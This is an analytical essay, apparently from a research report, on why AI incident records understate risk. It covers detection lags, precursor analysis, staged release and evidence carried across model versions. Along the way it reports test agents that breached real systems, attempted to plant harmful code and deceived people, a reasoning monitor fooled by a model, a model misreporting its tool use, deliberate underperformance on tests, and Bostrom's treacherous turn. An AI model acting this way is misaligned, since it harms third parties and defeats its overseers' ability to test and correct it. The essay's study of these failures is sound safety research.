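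All four Claude breaches in the corrected record happened in tests built by one outside firm, Irregular, which also ran the Gemini test. In each test, a mistake had left the internet accessible, so the breaches show what these models did under particular faulty conditions. The six runs are also not independent, since four of them involved attacks on the same company in the same exercise. No known harm came close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a threshold based on that definition would have had no qualifying incidents to draw on before or after the discoveries.

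The analyst and the developers both missed a warning. If Anthropic had noticed the January breach at the time, it could have told Irregular about the open connection, and the later breaches in Irregular's tests might never have happened. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations in July, on the day it first saw signs of trouble.

### Why the Hugging Face attack surfaced first

Although the attack on Hugging Face was the most recent of these events, it was the first to become public. Hugging Face noticed and announced it within days, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed their role on 21 July. Anthropic began its review two days later, Irregular informed the affected developers in late July, and OpenAI began searching its past training and evaluation runs, which Information Age says number in the billions.

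Being a technology company that depends on its own servers probably helped Hugging Face notice the attack on them. The other victims either missed the intrusions or did not connect them with AI. Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, learned of the breach 12 weeks later from an OpenAI email. In the Mythos 5 case, the package registry's automatic security removed the malicious package after about an hour, but the public learned only from Anthropic's report that an AI model had published it. Conspicuous attacks on alert victims become public within a week, so they dominate an early record. An analyst who took Hugging Face as typical would wrongly expect other AI intrusions to become public as quickly.

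The sequence also explains the lags in the table. The January breach took about seven months to discover and the earliest of the April breaches about three. Developers were searching old records at roughly the same time, so each lag mostly reflects when the breach occurred. The longer lag therefore doesn't mean that the January breach was harder to detect. Without the Hugging Face attack, the searches might have started much later, which would have made every lag longer.

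### Lags measured on discovered cases

Lags measured on discovered cases understate the true lag for the same reason that early AIDS estimates were too short: the slowest cases are still missing. Suppose intrusions happened at an even pace from January to November 2026, and that the time to discovery follows an exponential distribution. At the end of November an analyst calculates the mean lag of all the intrusions found so far:

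| True mean detection lag | Share of intrusions found by the end of November | Mean lag among those found |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 54% | 2.7 months |
| 24 months | 20% | 3.4 months |
| 60 months | 9% | 3.6 months |

Although the three true means differ by a factor of ten, the measured means are nearly the same. An 11-month record cannot contain a lag longer than 11 months, and recent intrusions can add only short lags. An observed mean of three and a half months could therefore occur whether companies find most of their intrusions by the end of the following year or most stay hidden for years.

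AIDS researchers could avoid this error by following infected people who were still well, but nobody can list undiscovered intrusions and follow them. The nearest substitute is to search old records thoroughly with a method whose miss rate is known. After finding the January breach, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known breaches again and no others of similar or worse severity.

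That is good evidence that Anthropic has few such breaches left to find, but four cases are a small test of a search method. A method that catches only 47 percent of breaches would still have a 5 percent chance of catching all four. Hidden breaches may also differ from the known ones. When Anthropic tested a separate monitor that reads models' reasoning, the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A search of one company's transcripts also cannot reveal breaches at developers that have not searched their own or did not keep their logs.

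### Hidden harm and delayed harm

These cases are evidence about detection and reporting, not latency. The Claude runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so each breach occurred within a day or two of the task starting. The rest of the delay came from slow detection and reporting. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably detect such behaviour, which should make future detection quicker.

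The cases show that F can be close to zero even for harms with almost no latency, so an analyst who allows carefully for latency but assumes immediate discovery will still give the record too much weight. They do not support a claim that AI agents cause harm years after they act. Someone could still misuse the stolen credentials later, which would be a delayed harm, but the companies have not reported any such misuse.

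### How long software flaws last

Software flaws can involve real latency, because a program can run normally for years before an attacker finds a programmer's mistake and the harm begins. Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs, gained a dangerous flaw in 2013. A researcher at Alibaba reported it privately in late November 2021. The internet company Cloudflare traced the earliest attack it could find to 1 December, and the flaw became public about nine days later. The latency was eight years, and the detection lag was little more than a week. A review of past attacks in 2020 would have found seven years of enormous exposure and no known harm from this flaw.

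Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured how long security flaws last in large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, Chromium and OpenSSL. They traced fixes for known flaws back through each project's version history to estimate when programmers had introduced the faulty code. The estimate for any single flaw is rough, but the errors largely cancel out in an average over many flaws. The mean lifetime was about four years, ranging from about two years in Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL. Lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution.

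These are lifetimes of flaws that someone has found and fixed, so they have the same bias as the intrusion lags. The average age of the flaws repaired each year rose over time, partly because the code was getting older. A project that began three years ago cannot have repaired a seven-year-old flaw. A flaw's lifetime also differs from latency, because defenders repair many flaws before anyone exploits them, and attackers exploit others long before they are repaired.

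### Code written by AI

Several studies from 2025 found that AI models often write insecure code. The security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks in which a known type of flaw was possible, and 45 percent of the results contained such a flaw (*2025 GenAI Code Security Report*). Newer and larger models did not do noticeably better. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 200 tasks from real projects. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61 percent of the tasks but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5 percent, so more than four fifths of its working solutions were insecure.

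Neither result shows that AI writes worse code than people do. Veracode did not compare AI with human programmers, and *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* used tasks on which human programmers had already introduced flaws. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, compared the two directly in December 2025. It examined 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and counted about 1.7 times as many problems per change in those that AI had helped write. That figure covers problems of every kind and depends on the company's own tool and on guesses about which changes had no AI help.

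All three studies inspected code soon after models had written it, so they measured how often flaws are present, not how often attackers later exploit them. Measuring exploitation requires code that has been in use for years, and little AI-written code has been. GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, appeared as a preview in June 2021 and mostly completed lines or short functions. Agents that write and change whole programs came into wide use only in 2025, so most of their code is less than two years old.

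Suppose programmers added agent-written code at an even pace over two years, and that its flaws last as long as those in older software. The effective-exposure formula then gives the share of flaws that people would have found and fixed by now:

| Mean lifetime of a flaw | Share found and fixed |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 57% |
| 2 years, as in Chromium | 37% |
| 4 years, the average | 21% |
| 7 years, as in OpenSSL | 13% |

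Assuming the average lifetime, nearly four out of five flaws would still be in use and unrepaired. If the amount of AI-written code doubled every year, the share of flaws found and fixed would level off at about 27 percent. A record showing few attacks on AI-written code would therefore be weak evidence that the code is safe, even if the record were complete.

The old lifetimes may overestimate how long flaws will go unnoticed in future. AI models are now good at finding flaws, as GPT-6 Astra's tests on Chrome showed. If defenders use such models widely, the mean lifetime could fall towards the value in the first row of the table, and a few years without recorded incidents would be much stronger evidence of safety. Attackers can use the models too, so flaws that might have stayed unnoticed for years could cause harm within months. That would also shorten the wait for evidence, but the evidence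 would come from actual harm.

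## Near misses and early signs as substitutes for waiting

The main reply to the problem of delay is that serious harm usually comes at the end of a chain of events, and the early events are more frequent and appear sooner. For example, an analyst can count the flaws in a program before anyone attacks it and estimate how many will eventually lead to harm. The hard part is estimating how often an early event leads to harm.

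### How the nuclear industry uses precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has applied this method to reactors since 1979. An expert committee had recommended it the year before, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

The program looks for precursors, which are events or faults that could have led to reactor core damage if something else had also gone wrong. Analysts take a computer model of the plant, mark the equipment that failed as failed, leave everything else at its usual failure probability, and calculate the chance of core damage. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts generally call an event a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at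 least one in 1,000. For equipment that was out of order without causing an emergency, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

The expected rate of serious harm is then

r₁q₁ + r₂q₂ + … + rₘqₘ

where r is the rate of each kind of precursor and q the probability that it leads to serious harm. In practice, analysts can add up q for every precursor observed and divide by the years of operation. Ten precursors with a q of 1 in 100,000 and one with a q of 1 in 1,000, over 100 reactor-years, give an estimate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ core damage accidents per reactor-year.

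Accidents are too rare to show on their own whether reactors are becoming safer. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018), Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues count five core damage accidents in 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, which leaves a tenfold range of uncertainty about the average rate. Precursors are much more common. The NRC's first study searched about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, which implied 2.3 × 10⁻³ severe core damage accidents per reactor-year. For 1980 and 1981 the estimate was 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, about a fourteenth of that. Sattison attributes the fall partly to more reliable systems and added protection, but warns against inferring long-run trends from the reports, because the models and selection rules kept changing.

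Counting all precursors equally can be a poor guide to risk, because a few of them may account for most of it. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors for 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65 percent of the total risk.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In February 2002, an inspection at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio led to the discovery of a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking coolant had corroded about 16.5 square inches of the lid down to its stainless steel lining. Later that year, the operator found that debris could have blocked the emergency sump, from which pumps would draw cooling water after a major leak.

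NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated how much these faults, together with a design flaw in some of the pumps, had raised the chance of core damage over the year before the discovery. Most of the risk came from one chain of events:

0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.005

Here 0.03 is the probability of a large leak during the year, 0.2 is the probability that debris would then block the sump, and 0.8 is the probability that operators could not restore cooling. For a plant in normal condition, the NRC put the probability of a large leak at only 5 in a million per year. Other chains of events brought the total to 0.006, six times the level for a significant precursor.

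The result ranged from a few thousandths to several hundredths, depending mainly on assumptions about the sump. With a sound lid, the sump problem would have added at most a few chances in 100,000, so its importance depended on the fault in the lid. An analyst who assessed each fault separately would have underestimated the risk.

Precursors can also stay hidden. The operator concluded that the lid had probably been leaking for six to eight years. Warning signs had appeared by 1999, when workers had to clean the air coolers nine times after several years of not needing to clean them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The operator later said that staff had recognised the individual problems but not what they meant together. An analyst reading the precursor record in 2000 would have found no sign of the growing cavity. Precursor counts therefore need the same correction for detection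 and reporting lags as harm counts.

The NRC's method mainly addresses the rarity of accidents. Once cooling fails, a reactor core can overheat within hours, and engineers can test the pumps and valves that should prevent it. No such tests exist for the later steps of a harm that takes ten years to develop. Even for reactors, the models are incomplete. Wheatley and colleagues note that they missed 30 percent of the non-negligible American precursors between 2000 and 2010.

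### The UK test runs of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced data suited to this kind of calculation by running 122 tests of seven AI models on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that in 10 of these tests, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, including an attempt to add harmful code to public software and attempts to deceive people. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

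If r is the share of runs with unsanctioned actions and q is the probability that such a run leads to serious harm, the expected harm per run is r × q. The observed r is 10/122, or 8.2 percent. AISI did not estimate q, so the table uses two illustrative values.

| Chance that a run with unsanctioned actions leads to serious harm | Expected serious harms per run | Expected serious harms in 10,000 runs |
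|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.0082 | 82 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000082 | 0.8 |

The estimate changes by a factor of 100, and the test results can hardly show which value is closer. If q were 1 in 10, there would still be a 35 percent chance that none of the ten runs led to serious harm. The 95 percent upper bound on q is about 26 percent, and even that assumes any harm would have appeared by now. By comparison, r is between about 4 and 15 percent, allowing for sampling error and assuming the runs were independent.

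The 19 actions were not fully independent. Most belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. The rate averaged 8.2 percent but also varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3 percent. The other five models took none in 44 runs, for which the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 7 percent.

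A plausible q also depends on what counts as serious. If it means a damaging breach at one organisation, a low q is hard to assume, because AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If it means thousands of deaths, the chance would be far smaller.

The test conditions differed from ordinary use in several ways. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. The tasks were difficult, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to target real people, and it is unclear when they understood that their actions were real. These conditions probably raised r. However, AISI stopped the tests within an hour of its security alert, while a private user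 might not notice anything wrong, so q could be higher in deployment.

Another set of tests shows how much r can vary. Anthropic's July review found breaches of real systems in 6 of 141,006 runs, a rate almost 2,000 times lower than AISI's. The two organisations counted different things, but the gap is too large to apply a rate from one setting to another without further evidence. If unsanctioned actions were 100 times rarer in deployment than in AISI's tests, a million deployed runs would still include about 820 of them. These would lead to about 82 serious harms if q were 1 in 10, or 0.8 if q were 1 in 1,000.

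### When a good sign goes with more deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a famous example of a misleading early sign. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and these seemed likely to prevent deaths.

The trial began enrolling patients in June 1987. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* explains that the researchers first gave patients the drugs openly, then randomised only those who responded. Every patient assigned to a drug had therefore already shown the good sign. In April 1989 they stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying.

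Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, gives the final figures. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). That is about one extra death for every 20 patients treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to control, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The researchers kept a third drug, moricizine, in the trial until August 1991, when they stopped it too because of excess deaths.

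The extra beats did predict death in untreated patients, but it was a mistake to assume that the link would hold under a treatment aimed at the beats. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have often applied the trial's result to patients with other heart conditions, although the trial included only people who had recently had a heart attack. An early sign and its link to harm both need testing in the people to whom the conclusion will apply.

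The same mistake is possible with AI. Suppose a developer trains a model to avoid unsanctioned actions, and their rate falls from 8 percent of test runs to 1 percent. If the remaining actions are harder to notice, the chance that each leads to serious harm might rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. Expected harm per run would then increase from

0.08 × 0.001 = 0.00008

to

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

In this invented example, the early sign would have improved eightfold while the risk rose two and a half times. A developer that tracked only the rate of unsanctioned actions could not rule out that this was happening.

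Researchers discovered the problem with the heart drugs by randomising patients and counting deaths, which took less than two years. For a harm with a 20-year latency, the same check would take decades. Early signs can also be too alarming, as when tissue surveys led to forecasts of hundreds of further vCJD deaths. But a false alarm mainly causes delay and lost benefits, while false reassurance can expose many more people to harm before anyone notices. Early signs are therefore usually a better reason to pause than to expand.

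### Near-miss reporting in other industries

To estimate r, analysts need fairly complete reports of near misses and a measure of how much people used the system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, medicines and dams.

Nuclear plants must report certain faults even if nobody is harmed. The NRC stations its own inspectors at every plant and can impose severe penalties, so Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". In 2024 the operators filed 165 reports. Analysts set aside 141 and examined the other 24, nine of which proved to be precursors. They identified a tenth through an inspection finding, although the operator had filed no such report.

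Aviation relies more on voluntary reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, but it has handed its best-known reporting system to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA guarantees anonymity and can offer some protection from liability. Wei and Heim explain that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because people are less willing to admit mistakes to an agency that may fine them. In an earlier, longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) note that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of workers. They also cite a study estimating that reports covered 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. An analyst can use such an estimate to correct a count for missing reports.

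Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. According to Wei and Heim, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. Because the American and European laws mostly cover confirmed harm, developers largely decide which near misses to publish. Analysts cannot estimate r from cases selected this way.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI published its results a week after discovering the actions, on the same day as a second testing organisation described similar incidents. AISI also gave the total number of runs and the number for the two models involved, which are needed to calculate r. It is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. Developers could report in the same way at regular intervals, using a fixed definition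 and including periods when they found nothing. They would also have to say when their monitoring improved.

### Staged release with a waiting period

A developer could instead release a model to a limited group, wait long enough for most harm to appear, and only then expand access. This differs from confidence bootstrapping, which counts a period of operation as evidence as soon as it ends without a mishap.

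If n people start using a product at the same time and none has come to recorded harm after W years, the 95 percent upper bound on the share eventually harmed is

3 / (n × F(W))

where F(W) is again the probability that a harm would be on record by then. A developer can reach the same bound with a small group and a long wait, or with a large group and a short one. The table shows the waits needed for a bound of 0.1 percent if delays are exponential with a mean of ten years.

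| People in the first stage | Waiting period | People eventually harmed if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 9.2 years | 5 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 years | 10 |
| 30,000 | 1.1 years | 30 |
| 100,000 | 4 months | 100 |

A larger first stage saves time but puts more people at risk before the developer knows how risky the system is. It also makes the result more dependent on the assumed delay. If no harm can appear in the first three years, every wait in the table grows by three years, and a developer that released to 100,000 people and expanded after four months would have learned nothing. The data also support a weaker bound if the developer underestimates the mean delay. With a true mean of 50 years, observing 10,000 people for 3.6 years would support a bound of only about 0.44 percent.

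To set a waiting period, a developer therefore needs to know how long the slower harms take to appear, including the lags in detection and reporting. The average delay is not enough, because if delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of ten years, 37 percent of harms have still not appeared after ten years, and 90 percent have appeared only after 23 years. Evidence about such long delays has to come from how the harm arises or from similar harms elsewhere.

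Commercial pressure makes even short waits difficult. Expanding access slowly, in stages, is still useful without the full wait, but only while the developer controls who can use the model.

### Safety factors

A safety factor allows use to continue, but only well below the highest level that seems safe. The radium committee set its limit at a tenth of the amount that had killed people. When no incidents have been recorded, the factor must be large enough to allow for harm that has not yet appeared.

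For the developer with 3,000 deployments begun evenly over two years, a mean delay of ten years raised the upper bound on the harm rate from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent. If risk is proportional to exposure, such as hours of use per week, cutting exposure to about one eleventh brings the bound back to 0.1 percent. With a mean delay of 50 years, the developer would need to cut exposure by a factor of about 51. If harm takes at least three years to appear, no factor calculated from the record would be large enough.

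The right factor also depends on how risk changes with exposure. If risk rises with the square of exposure, cutting exposure to 30% of its current level reduces risk about elevenfold. If risk hardly changes until exposure falls below some threshold, the same cut might achieve little. A developer therefore needs to estimate both the share of eventual harm that would be visible by now and how much a given cut in exposure would reduce harm. A generous factor can cover moderate errors in both estimates, but someone still has to judge how large those errors could be.

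Safety factors are harder to apply to capability than to usage. A company can halve the hours that people spend with a chatbot, but there is no agreed way to define a model that is half as capable of breaking into computers. The company could instead offer only models that are several generations old. If harm takes 18 months to appear, those models would have to be about seven releases behind at OpenAI's recent pace, so the safety factor would amount to an 18-month waiting period.

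## Whether records from today's AI systems apply to more capable ones

A developer that offers only old models can judge each one by its own record. Most developers also want to use a record to decide whether to give the same model to more people, let people use it for longer, or release a more capable successor. Wider use requires an estimate of how often rare events occur, longer use requires knowledge of how harm builds up, and a successor requires some reason to think it resembles the model before it.

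### More use of the same model

Testers may try a few thousand queries on a model that will later answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate from a small test how bad the worst queries in a much larger deployment will be.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time. It might refuse to explain how to make chlorine gas 9,999 times and then explain it once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers, or calculate the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. A test that produces no harmful answers can therefore still show how likely each query was to produce one.

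Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n meets or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −log Q(n) often follows a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in n divides −log Q(n) by the same factor. Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten riskiest queries in a test and extrapolate it to larger n.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this table. The exponent halves from 6 to 3, so the forecast halves it again at each later step.

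| One query in | Reaches an elicitation probability of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^(−1.5), or 3.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^(−0.75), or 18% | Forecast |

Running each test query once would have about a 0.1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer. For 100,000 queries from the same source, the chance rises to about 74 percent, with a forecast of 1.3 harmful answers. Applying the rule of three to 1,000 harmless answers would have given an upper limit of 300 harmful answers in those 100,000 queries. The forecast is much more precise because it assumes a shape for the tail of the distribution.

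To test the method, the researchers generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were off by far more than a factor of ten.

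They also gave a model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average. In both experiments, the simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, whereas a real deployment could be a million times larger.

Later work gives mixed support. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applied extreme value theory to 7,725 paraphrased harmful requests and reported that it could model the risk from unseen ones. But it used 30 percent of the requests for testing and 70 percent for deployment, so the forecast only had to cover a deployment set 2.3 times the size of the test set. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic in a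 public dataset and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the method needs a tail that stays straight out to deployment scale, and a test that includes the kinds of query that will turn out to be worst. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of prompts, so a test of 44 prompts has an 87 percent chance of containing none, and the other prompts provide little information about how the model responds to such attacks. They propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but they acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score might lower the score without becoming safer.

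Even a perfect forecast of this kind would cover only one version of a model, because retraining changes the elicitation probabilities. The method also requires a grader to recognise harm in the answer itself. If an answer does damage only years later, testers cannot score and rank the queries. The method can forecast how many people will receive dangerous instructions, but not how many will eventually act on them.

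### Longer use of the same model

A forecast based on the number of queries treats 1,000 people having one conversation each the same as one person having 1,000 conversations. That is reasonable for chemical instructions but not for harm that builds up with use, as with the companion chatbot, where each conversation could have a low elicitation probability.

A model's measured behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For the median type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during this time, which may explain part of the variation. A month of records may therefore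 describe the following months poorly, even before any delayed harm appears.

### From one model to its successor

Williams and colleagues also tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They took real conversations with an older model, removed everything after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use.

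Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, its average score was no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. So the old model's record was a fairly good guide to the new model's rates of common misbehaviour that a grader can see immediately, largely because many of those rates hardly changed.

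The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live product, and better engineering might remove those differences.

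Rare failures are harder to forecast. A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) raises the same objection. New abilities also make forecasting harder, because people seldom ask a model to do things it cannot do. Old conversations therefore contain few situations in which a successor could use an ability that its predecessor lacked. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such jumps in ability.

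### How far capability moves while evidence matures

If capability on some measure doubles every d months and harm takes L months to enter the record, then by the time the evidence about a model matures, the most capable models have advanced by a factor of

2^(L/d)

With a four-month doubling time and a one-year delay, the factor is 2³, or 8.

METR measures a model's capability by the length of task it completes half the time, where length is the working time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months using a stricter success rate of 80 percent.

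| Delay before harm is on record | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 17 | 8 | 3.6 |
| 18 months | 71 | 23 | 6.9 |
| 3 years | About 5,000 | 512 | 48 |

The choice of doubling time matters a great deal, and the right one cannot be determined from recent data. In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had raised the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that length by spring. The bottom row assumes that a trend lasts three more years, which is not certain.

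A safety factor of ten, like the one for radium, covers 3.3 doublings of capability. If capability doubles every four months, it exceeds that margin after about 13 months.

Doubling the length of task a model can handle does not necessarily double the danger, though. A model that can work alone for 16 hours may be little more dangerous than one that can work for eight, or it may be the first that can complete a whole cyberattack. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has no doubling time. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a one-year delay leaves the incident record about 14 points behind the best model, but the index does not show how many points separate a safe model from a dangerous one.

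### Carrying evidence across versions

Engineers who replace safety-critical software face a similar question, and often argue that the new system is no worse than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, examined what conclusions that argument can support. They used conservative Bayesian inference, which draws the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs.

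Suppose the assessor knows that the old system fails once in 10,000 demands, and is 99 percent confident that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, a new system that is worse fails every time. Before any testing, its expected probability of failure is then at most

1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0101

This is about 100 times the old system's rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent doubt.

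Even if an assessor is certain that a new system is better than the old one, Littlewood and colleagues show that it is too optimistic to use beliefs about the old system as the starting point for testing the new one. Suppose the old system has a 90 percent chance of failing once in a million demands and a 10 percent chance of failing once in ten. A thousand successful tests would practically rule out the bad case. But the improved system's bad case might be one failure in 1,000 demands, and a system that fails that often has a 37 percent chance of passing all the tests. Because the improvement has made the fault harder to find, the new system's expected probability of failure after passing is about 40 times higher than the assessor would calculate from the old beliefs.

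Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles an updated self-driving car would need, given this kind of doubt, to support the same claim as the original version. With strong prior confidence in the original's design, 69 million miles without a death would justify 95 percent confidence in it.

| Confidence that the update is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
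| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80 percent, the update needs more testing than the original did, because the assessor has strong beliefs about the original design but only a weaker belief about how the two compare. More safe miles in the original eventually increase the testing the update needs. In the most pessimistic case, a spotless record suggests that the original was exceptionally safe and that the update is less safe.

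Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, found a similar limit for an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. With 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure gave as much evidence as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less. They leave software updates to future work, although Salako and Muhammad describe earlier papers by the group that apply an improvement assumption to changed vehicles.

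The assumption that a new version is no worse than the old one is hard to justify for a more capable AI model. A manufacturer that repairs a known fault in a car's software can point to the repair. An AI developer may have good evidence that its new model follows instructions better, but that model may also be able to do more damage when it fails or when someone misuses it. Under the beliefs that Zhao and colleagues assume, if confidence that the new version is no worse is 10 percent or lower, the worst-case method provides no support for the safety claim, however long the old record is.

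When harm is delayed, a model's incident record is less informative even about that model, let alone its successor. Suppose people use a model evenly over the 75 days before its successor appears, which was the gap between GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.2 models, and harm takes ten years on average to appear. When the successor appears, only about 1 percent of that use counts as effective exposure. A full year of use followed by ten years of waiting would be far more informative, but the results would come too late to help decide whether the successor is safe.

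Records from older models can still help estimate how long harm takes to appear. If the delay comes mostly from people, institutions or the way attackers work, it may be similar for several generations of models. For example, the time that users of an old chatbot took to become dependent on it could help a developer decide how long to follow users of a new one, even if the share of users who become dependent has changed.

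### The lag before tests find a dangerous capability

Developers rely on tests partly to avoid this wait, but tests have a lag of their own. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model it by placing dangerous capabilities on a single scale. A function r(y) describes how sensitive the available tests are at danger level y. If a model has reached level y and the threshold is at y\*, the probability that every relevant test has missed the crossing is

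exp(−∫ r(u) du), taken from y\* to y

When a model has just crossed a threshold, the crossing is easy to miss because few tests have a difficulty between the threshold and the model's actual level. As models improve, more tests fall in that range and can reveal the crossing.

In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and models gain one level per period. A sensitive set of tests detects the crossing after half a period on average. A set a quarter as sensitive takes 1.5 periods when it detects the crossing, and has an 8 percent chance of still missing it when models reach level 10. If evaluators have few tests above level 6, that chance rises to about 40 percent.

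If each level were one doubling of capability and took four months, a lag of 1.5 levels would be six months. For a harm that takes 18 months to appear, such tests would warn of it a year before the first incident. But these sensitivities are invented, and Bova and colleagues found it difficult to infer real ones from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation. Their model also leaves out false alarms.

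Tests will probably be less sensitive for more dangerous models, where sensitivity matters most, because competition leaves little time to build them and a model may underperform on purpose. Developers under a tight deadline may also dismiss a correct warning as a false positive, so a danger can be detected quickly and still get no response.

### Good behaviour that depends on opportunity

Underperformance on tests is a mild version of a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an AI system with harmful goals would have reason to cooperate while it was weak, because open misbehaviour would lead people to correct it or shut it down. That reason would disappear once the system was strong enough to succeed. Bostrom called the resulting change in behaviour a "treacherous turn".

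In Bostrom's scenario, automated trucks crash, military drones fire at civilians, and investigators blame the machines' poor judgement. Smarter systems have fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. The incident record is accurate, but it comes from systems that could not have gained by turning against people.

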